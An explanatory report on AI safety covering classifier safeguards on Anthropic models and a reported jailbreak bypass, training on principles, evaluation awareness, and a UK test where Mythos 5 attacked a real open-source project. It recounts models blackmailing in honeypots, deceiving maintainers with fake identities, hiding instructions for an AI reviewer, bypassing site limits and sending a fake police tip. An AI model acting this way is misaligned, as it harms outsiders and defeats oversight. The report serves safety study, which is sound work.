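Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it to a small group of approved organisations. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user received a notice.

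Anthropic reported in the model's documentation that Fable 5, with its classifiers on, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Without them, it would score the same as Mythos 5. The public version's limits in this field therefore come mainly from the filter, although Anthropic also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Sending a request to a weaker model inconveniences an innocent user less than refusing it does, so the company could flag requests more readily.

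Anthropic set the thresholds very cautiously. Suppose a classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1. Blocking everything above 0.2 instead of 0.5 stops more disguised attacks, but also blocks more harmless questions. Anthropic calls the extra range of blocked scores a safety margin. Like the 10 mg/dL margin in the insulin shield, it covers moderate errors by the classifier, but not a harmful request that the classifier scores as plainly safe.

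Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as developing exploits. They should allow clearly defensive work, such as fixing known flaws. The fourth group is low-risk work that could help attackers or defenders. The classifiers block a large fraction of it because of the safety margin.

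The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That rate is far higher than the 0.05% of requests in the tests of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, although a session can contain many requests. Some interventions were plainly mistaken. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the author describes being switched to the weaker model after asking Fable 5 "What is protein?"

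Before the launch, paid testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Fable 5 had also complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message cyber requests, which were tried with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to both models on June 12, and that Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it couldn't verify its users' nationality. Anthropic then trained a new classifier and restored Fable 5 on July 1.

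Anthropic considered the bypass minor because the method had led Fable 5 to identify software flaws that several weaker models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it reported that a US government testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it was trained to stop that technique. Like a guard's score on a public benchmark, the figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a new attack. The retraining also made the classifier flag more harmless programming requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* acknowledged that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

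Retraining can also make a classifier flag fewer harmless requests. In August Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement gives no attack success rates from before and after the change.

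At launch, a further safeguard made Fable 5 less helpful with requests about developing advanced language models, without notifying the user. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from AI researchers and others within hours. Anthropic apologised and, as Willison recorded, began visibly handing such requests over to Opus 4.8 instead. Secrecy offers some defence, because attackers can't easily search for a way round a filter if they don't know it has acted. But honest users then can't tell a wrongful block from a poor answer, so they can't report the mistake.

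Anthropic has since applied the same arrangement to other models. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, it sends some higher-risk requests to a less capable model and blocks others outright. It also keeps the traffic of its most capable models for 30 days to look for attacks that the classifiers missed and attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic can then improve the classifiers or close accounts, but it can't take back answers that attackers have already received.

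## Language models trained on principles and tested in new situations

Like the classifiers around Claude, a model with ordinary safety training learns from examples rather than from the written rules behind them. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried teaching models the rules, or the reasons for them, so the models can apply them in situations their training didn't cover.

### Reasoning from written rules

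OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI starts with a model that has had no safety training and prompts it with a user's request and the relevant part of the safety specification. The model writes its reasoning, which usually refers to the rules, and then an answer. OpenAI then deletes the specification from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a second model that has the specification scores the answers.

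In one example, a user encoded a request for a payment method the police couldn't trace, and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1, the first model in the series, decoded the request, recalled the rule against helping people break the law, and concluded that it should refuse. OpenAI reported that the training method generalized well to unfamiliar safety situations. Compared with the older GPT-4o, o1 resisted more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests, although the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

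Reasoning before answering doesn't make a model safer by itself. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model whose reasoning can be turned on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter version. The rise in the largest version, from 18.3% to 20.0%, could be due to chance. So if deliberative alignment works, it is probably because the model has learned to reason about the rules.

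### What a model does when it suspects a test

A September 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, used deliberative alignment to discourage covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reused some of the study's tests, which check, for instance, whether an agent falsifies a log or colludes with another agent.

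Covert actions became rarer after the training, but this could also be because the model got better at recognizing tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) point out in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that a model may behave differently when it infers that it is being tested. Suppose a model acts covertly in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and in 5% of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes one test in five, its measured rate is 17%. If training only raises the share of tests it recognizes to four in five, the measured rate falls to 8%, but its behaviour in real use stays the same.

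To separate the two explanations, researchers can change a model's awareness of the test without changing the situation. They can add or delete remarks about testing in the model's reasoning, or alter the activations associated with those remarks. Results so far are mixed. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made harmful actions more likely in some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites another team that added and removed such remarks in open-weight models and found small effects at most.

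Models can recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions doesn't show how often they recognize one. Heidari and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of six open-weight models. In every model, the probe distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the probe's score hardly predicted which answers did. The gap between recognizing tests and mentioning them may be growing in leading models. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models after a task whether they had been in a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

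More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many dangers of interest arise only in high-stakes jobs that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model in such a job could reasonably suspect it was being tested, however convincing the details.

### Teaching Claude reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from a different kind of training, meant to correct a serious fault in the Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team measured this with "honeypots", tests in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong: blackmail, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime.

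They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI resisted the temptation, but this helped surprisingly little. They then had a model write the training answers with extra instructions in its prompt, such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. The new answers described the same good conduct but also explained the ethics behind it.

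| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned actions in honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct only | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The last row is the important one for generalization because in that dataset a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice in a chat, whereas in the honeypots the AI faces the dilemma itself and can act on it using software tools. The advice dataset also had only 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set of scenarios.

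The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite every answer to fit Claude's constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and is a different document from the lists that Anthropic used for its classifiers.

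The team also trained models on the constitution more directly, through synthetic documents about it and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. None of the stories targeted the honeypots, but together with the documents they reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) found a similar effect for jailbreaks. They trained small sets of add-on weights on documents that were consistent with a constitution and contained no harmful requests, and models with these weights resisted more attacks. A developer can strengthen the weights' effect, but the model then complies with fewer harmless requests.

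Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose original training predated the publication of the honeypots, so the models couldn't have read about them, but a model could still notice that a situation looks contrived. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, which is better evidence that the training taught something general. Training on honeypot scenarios had a more limited effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received it, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

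Training a model on stories about well-behaved AIs doesn't always make it behave better. OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs face a choice and act well. It trained a second model on documents in which they act badly, and a third on neither. On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the first model did best and the second did worst. But the first two scored about the same on most tests in realistic conversations, and all three were about equal on average in tests of agents. Anthropic may have had better results because its documents describe a character in detail, while OpenAI's mostly describe single decisions. OpenAI also gave its models no other safety training, whereas Anthropic's best results came from combining several kinds.

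### From health advice to computer code

OpenAI got much better results when it rewarded good behaviour directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in fields from law to engineering. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and a comparison model had the same amount of training without them.

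The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3. A control experiment that used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness produced no significant improvement, so the gains came from what the training rewarded rather than from the topics of the conversations.

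In the strictest test of generalization, the extra training conversations were all about health. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of these tests uses programming tasks that are impossible to pass without cheating. The model's score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best. Training on health conversations had apparently made the model more honest in writing code, though it was still far from reliable.

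Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for test awareness by looking separately at 16 tests built from real users' conversations, which a model is less likely to recognize as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 tests works out to about 11.5 points. The difference may mean that test awareness inflated the gains on those 37 tests, or that the model had fewer chances to misbehave in real conversations. Either way, some of the improvement seems to carry over to ordinary use.

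With trait training, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% in the safety tests. The extra refusals don't explain most of the gains, however. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

### Later training that rewards breaking the rules

Training on principles can also outlast some further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, though that training aimed at harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction. Jagadeesh and colleagues instead fine-tuned their model to give bad medical advice. Its score on a health test fell by 0.31, almost as much as a comparison model's, which fell by 0.35. But its score on a general test of misalignment fell by only 0.08, compared with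 0.36, so the harm stayed mostly within the subject of the fine-tuning. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, however, so a large amount of any reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

Principles held up much less well when later training rewarded breaking them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, a constitution with five rules, including to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. They then rewarded both the original model and the models taught the constitution for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, up from 8%. The models with the constitution did so for 60%, but they had caught up by 120 steps. The rule against harm didn't cause this delay, since a constitution without that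 rule slowed the change about as much.

The models retained their rules, but in 92% of their harmful answers the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. In one case, the argument was that a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". This is a risk for any method that relies on reasoning from a specification, because later training can reward the model for finding exceptions. However, a monitor could check the reasoning for such arguments.

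Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that stated the same rules with and without reasons, and found little difference. This seems to contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, but the constitution with reasons justified avoiding harm by arguing that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, whereas Anthropic's training data discussed the ethics of each situation. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where training encourages cheating. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that principles survived in earlier work because the later training didn't reward the opposite behaviour. This explanation would also fit the covert-action study, in which further training on other skills weakened the effect only slightly.

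### Taking away a safety instruction

Deliberative alignment removes the specification from the prompt before the model trains on the answers, so the model is trained under the same conditions in which it will be used. Latif and colleagues kept a safety instruction in the prompt throughout training and removed it only for the final test. Their experiment resembles the ones that switched off a robot's filter, except that an instruction influences the model's choices without blocking any.

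They used VibeThinker-3B, a small open-weight model that other developers had trained to reason well about mathematics, which had made it somewhat less safe. The instruction was to assess each request, refuse harmful ones and help with the rest. An AI judge rewarded refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. The judge also read the visible reasoning, which can contain dangerous details even when the answer is a refusal.

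One training method was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common kind of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the better ones more probable. The other method, ESPG, makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy's answers, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. A second term pulls each weight back towards its starting value:

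new θ = θ + α·g − α·λ(θ − θ_start)

Here θ is the current weight, g is the direction given by the scores, α is the step size and λ is the strength of the pull. With λ = 10, the value used in the experiment, the pull on a weight that has drifted by 0.02 is 0.2. The weight moves further away only if g is larger than 0.2.

The table shows results on 200 harmful requests, with eight responses to each and no safety instruction.

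| Training | Different training prompts | Unsafe responses | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| GRPO | 1,000 | 15.2% | 88.0% |
| ESPG without the pull | 30 | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| ESPG | 30 | 9.9% | 92.5% |

GRPO had no measurable effect once the instruction was gone, while ESPG cut unsafe responses by about a third. That brought the model roughly back to the level of the general-purpose model it was built from, at 10.5%.

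The comparison between GRPO and ESPG is uneven. GRPO used many more prompts but generated only 19,200 training answers, compared with 90,000 for ESPG. Latif and colleagues also tried GRPO with between 30 and 800 prompts and didn't get a comparable result. They don't attribute the difference to the method. The last two rows are easier to interpret because only the pull differs, and it accounts for a drop of 3.8 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1). Staying close to the original weights may have preserved the model's existing safe habits, but no experiment tested this.

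Each row comes from a single training run, and the same AI model judged both the training and the test. The team had also checked earlier versions of the method on these 200 requests, which may have favoured the final version. They didn't test the finished models on the same requests with the instruction, so it isn't clear whether GRPO's model had learned to depend on the instruction or had learned little about safety. Either way, a developer who trains with an instruction should also test without it if users can leave it out.

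### Practice with trick questions

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, made language models more resistant to jailbreaks by training them on data that had almost nothing to do with safety. They collected 72,000 trick questions, mostly from a Chinese internet forum. A typical one asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model that answers based only on the short distance recommends walking, even though the car has to be there. They expected training on such questions to help a model detect a harmful aim behind an innocent description.

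During training, a frozen copy of the model gets each question along with a note explaining the trap in it. The model being trained gets only the question and writes its own answer. Training then moves its word probabilities closer to the copy's. Some models then had ordinary safety training on 5,000 requests, half of which were harmful and none of which were jailbreaks. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, one of the three models in the study. The middle columns show how often three sets of attacks produced an unsafe or controversial answer.

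| Training | Strata-Sword | WildJailbreak | SafeDialBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 77% | 65% | 4% |
| Trick questions | 30% | 47% | 59% | 2% |
| Safety examples | 23% | 65% | 59% | 6% |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 14% | 41% | 50% | 8% |

Adding trick questions before safety training lowered the success rate of attacks in all nine comparisons across the three models, by 12 points on average. It also raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.8 to 2.0 points compared with safety training alone (only two to five more refusals in a test of 250 requests). The size of that increase is uncertain because the counts are so small and each version of each model was trained once.

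The improvement may have a different cause than Wang and colleagues expected. They had a judge examine the models' reasoning about disguised harmful requests. After safety training, models that had practised on trick questions worked out the real request about as often as models that hadn't, but were 14 to 16 points more likely to apply a safety rule before they started planning a harmful answer. They seem to have become better at acting on a danger once they recognized it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the questions from that of the training method, so training on ordinary questions with the same method might also have helped.

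The extra refusals may depend on the kind of safety training that follows. When Wang and colleagues combined trick questions with a more advanced method, which trains a model to check the safety of answers, the average success rate of attacks fell from 17.4% to 15.1%, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 4.2% to 3.1%.

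## A cybersecurity test run with the safeguards off

The models in the previous section faced most of their hard choices in simulations or chats, where a bad action harmed nobody. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave several leading models hacking challenges and a live internet connection, and Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. Both organisations involved published analyses in October, UK AISI in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and Anthropic in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

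### The task and the missing safeguards

The challenges were capture-the-flag games, in which the player breaks into a simulated network and retrieves a protected piece of data. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, which Anthropic describes as its standard practice at the time. It had also turned off the safeguards on public models such as Claude Fable 5, including the classifiers that block hacking requests. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the institute's account of a later test, explains that turning the classifiers off lets testers measure what a model attempts when nothing intervenes. Nobody had told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

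The approved organisations that use Mythos 5 also work without Fable 5's classifiers, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out. They therefore depend on the model's own restraint and any controls they add themselves.

Some of the instructions also mistakenly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution, so the model had little or no chance of succeeding by permitted means. Mythos 5 received these instructions in 10 runs and tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

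The institute's August incident report, which Willison quotes, covers 122 attempts at two challenges between July 25 and 28. In 10 of those attempts, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, apparently in one of its 35 attempts.

### An attack on a real software project

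In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share and jointly edit code. It decided to plant malicious code in a project there, expecting the machine to download it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it uses. The project belonged to people with no connection to the test, and Mythos 5 had not adequately checked that the test network used it.

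Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) describes how the model then got around GitHub's sign-up checks, proposed a change containing the malicious code, and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer ran some of the model's code in isolation and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then created a second fake identity to vouch for the change. XenoSpectrum reports that when a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them, and tried to put the malicious code back.

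The maintainers never approved the change. Mythos 5 was still pressing them when it ran out of tokens and the run ended. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm from this or any other run, but in a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, it said it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person. Suspicious human reviewers, who were not part of the test's safety arrangements, kept the malicious code out of the project.

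The other eight runs followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In six, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at a password for the evaluation computer. In five, it expected an AI system to review its code and tried to hide instructions for the reviewer in the code. It also published a fake payment page to spread malware and tried to log in to a real developer's account.

### Replays with edited evidence

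Both organisations replayed the most serious run from several points, with no connection to the real internet. Anthropic edited the earlier transcript in some of its replays, and Bot Mutiny reports the results below.

| Start of the replay | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | Attack began in 83% |
| Before the attack | The model's reasoning notes possible harm to real people | Attack began in 13% |
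| Middle or late in the attack | None | Model stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late in the attack | The transcript shows that the developers are real | Model stopped by itself in 5% |

Anthropic suggests that the attack had a kind of "momentum", but timing may not be the whole explanation. The early edit put a concern about harm into the model's own reasoning, while the late edit only supplied a fact.

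Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute tested the effect of giving the model facts more thoroughly in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it periodically continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated and added up to 16 clarifications. These stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.

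With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, either by carrying out a further attack or by preparing one. With only 25 replays, the true rate could be as low as about 86%. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 replays.

A direct prohibition therefore worked most of the time, but the facts that made the attack wrong had no measurable effect. This is a serious weakness in an unfamiliar situation, because a developer can only write prohibitions for dangers somebody has foreseen. The 3 failures may slightly overstate the problem, because such a prohibition would normally come from the user or the system's standing instructions, where the model might follow it more reliably than in a summary.

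### The model's answers when asked

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task. Once the summary contained about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate stayed the same.

Mythos 5 could state the rule, apply it correctly to the case at hand, and still break it. Anyone who had checked its safety by questioning it would have received reassuring answers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they would need details of the training to confirm this. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, however, training a model to give ethical advice also improved its actions elsewhere.

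Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. This finding depends partly on the wording of the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

In the replays, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

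When Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often poor. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of planted bait, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the computer's clock showing 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason and found that Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model they tested. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, and so allowed the attack to continue.

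They regard this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. A strong assumption that everything in a hacking exercise is simulated could also produce one-sided errors. But that assumption would not explain why the model attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed.

### Newer models in a wider test

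To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the institute's team ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge had a permitted target, and they recorded whether the model attacked somebody else instead.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
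| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, which a more skilled model might overcome, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be wrong or out of scope. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it reached its text limit.

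Anthropic's newer models also did better in its replays. Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of cases, although they were continuing from a transcript another model had produced. Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed. The institute is less sure, because the newer Claude models also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, and models may behave better when they suspect a test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs.

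### What a filter would have stopped

The cyber classifiers were off in the original test and in all of the institute's replays, so the incident doesn't show how much they would have prevented. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That is plausible, since those classifiers are meant to block exploit development, but only repeating the same test with them on could confirm it.

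A matched run would repeat the task from the same starting point and count the attacks that got through. Hacking the simulated network was the assigned task, so a classifier that blocks hacking would probably have ended many runs before the model reached GitHub. Attacks on outsiders might therefore fall to zero even if the classifier couldn't distinguish a stranger's project from a permitted target, which security professionals need a filter to do. The fake endorsements might also be harder to catch than the malicious code, because a message praising a software change looks harmless unless the reader knows who wrote it.

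Some evidence suggests that monitors can miss this kind of behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor for reviewing transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning justified its actions. A monitor that relies on the agent's account of the situation can repeat the agent's mistake, much as a water-tank shield fails when its gauge is wrong.

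The incident is an imperfect test of trained-in restraint too. The faulty instructions blocked the intended solution, and the exercise rewarded breaking into computers. Even so, Mythos 5 left outsiders alone in 34 of its 43 runs. The institute's findings cover only hacking challenges, so they don't show how often the model would break its rules in ordinary work.

### Cutting off the internet

On October 9, two weeks before the two analyses appeared, Anthropic published a broader review of unintended actions by Claude on real websites. Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, both in tests and in internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). In one test, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".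 Anthropic judged the attack on the GitHub project more severe than any case in this review.

Anthropic responded to the review by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. The institute has also committed to running its hacking tests offline until it has stronger controls. UK AISI argues that test environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected." Disconnecting a test from the internet is a simple form of external enforcement. No person or filter has to judge whether a target is real, and a model that is mistaken about its target can't harm anyone outside the test.

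But the disconnection has to work. Anthropic had earlier examined four incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left Claude online. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a second layer of protection, a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

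Suspending internet access for evaluations also does nothing to make ordinary use safer. Anthropic confirmed that during an internal statistics project Claude had bypassed a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. An agent that gathers data online needs the web, so a developer would have to restrict particular sites or actions instead of cutting off access.

Offline tests may also reveal less about how a model would behave online, because they need a simulated internet and the model may detect the simulation. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs in the wider test, its reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, so its 32% attack rate might have been different with a real connection.

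## The case for trained values and the case for monitors

Disconnecting a hacking test from the internet protects outsiders whatever the model tries to do, while better training aims to keep the model from attacking them. These responses reflect different views about what developers should rely on as agents become more capable.

### Motives and options

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later helped write *Claude's Constitution*, describes how developers might train advanced AI systems to turn down real chances to escape human control. Escaping human control is a much more serious failure than a chatbot answering one harmful question, and Carlsmith treats misuse by attackers as a separate problem.

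In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an AI wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do and what it stands to gain or lose. Safety training is a form of motivation control, and a filter is a form of option control. He illustrates the difference with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but would then have to live on the run. Carlsmith presents her decision as a diagram, which a simple formula can approximate. She steals if

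p(W − M) − (1 − p)F > J

where p is the chance of success, W is how much she wants the money, M is how much she objects to lying and stealing, F is how much she fears failure, and J is how much she values her present life.

Suppose W is 100, M is 30, F is 60 and J is 10. At p = 0.5 the left side is 35 − 30 = 5, so she stays honest. If the company's security lapses and p rises to 0.8, the left side is 56 − 12 = 44, and she steals. A colleague with stronger scruples (M = 80) would stay honest even at p = 0.8, because the left side would be 16 − 12 = 4.

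Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on two extremes: an AI that people could trust with unlimited power, and protections that work however bad an AI's motives are. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

The balance changes as an AI becomes more capable. When p is close to 1, fear of failure hardly matters, and an AI with many ways to succeed can probably find one it doesn't object to. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith therefore expects option control to be most useful for earlier systems. He thinks developers will probably also need a mature science of motivation control by the time they build superintelligent systems, which would be far better than people at nearly every mental task.

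This framework fits an agent that weighs its options, but Mythos 5 seems to have been trying to finish an assigned task rather than to gain power. Many of the attacking runs in UK AISI's replays contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people, and an objection to causing harm won't restrain an agent that doesn't consider the harm.

### Judgment where instructions run out

The strongest reason to train values into a model is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. OpenAI relied on this argument in October 2026 when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version groups its guidance under five values: following what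 people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and taking care. It also drops most of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

A general principle can cover cases that a list of bans would miss. For example, the new Spec says a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model to which this rule didn't apply, attacked real people after deciding on poor evidence that they were simulated. A ban on planting code in GitHub projects would have covered only its most serious attack, while a habit of treating outsiders as real would also have covered the fake payment page and the attempt to log in to a developer's account.

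In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the passage mentions only side effects, when a model should treat all the effects of its actions as real. The wording could matter in a hacking exercise, where an agent may see an attack as the task itself rather than a side effect.

OpenAI also limits how far a model should follow its own judgment. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model that only follows instructions literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed". But it also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. In Mowshowitz's view, the Spec is still a set of rules for action, while Claude's constitution emphasizes character.

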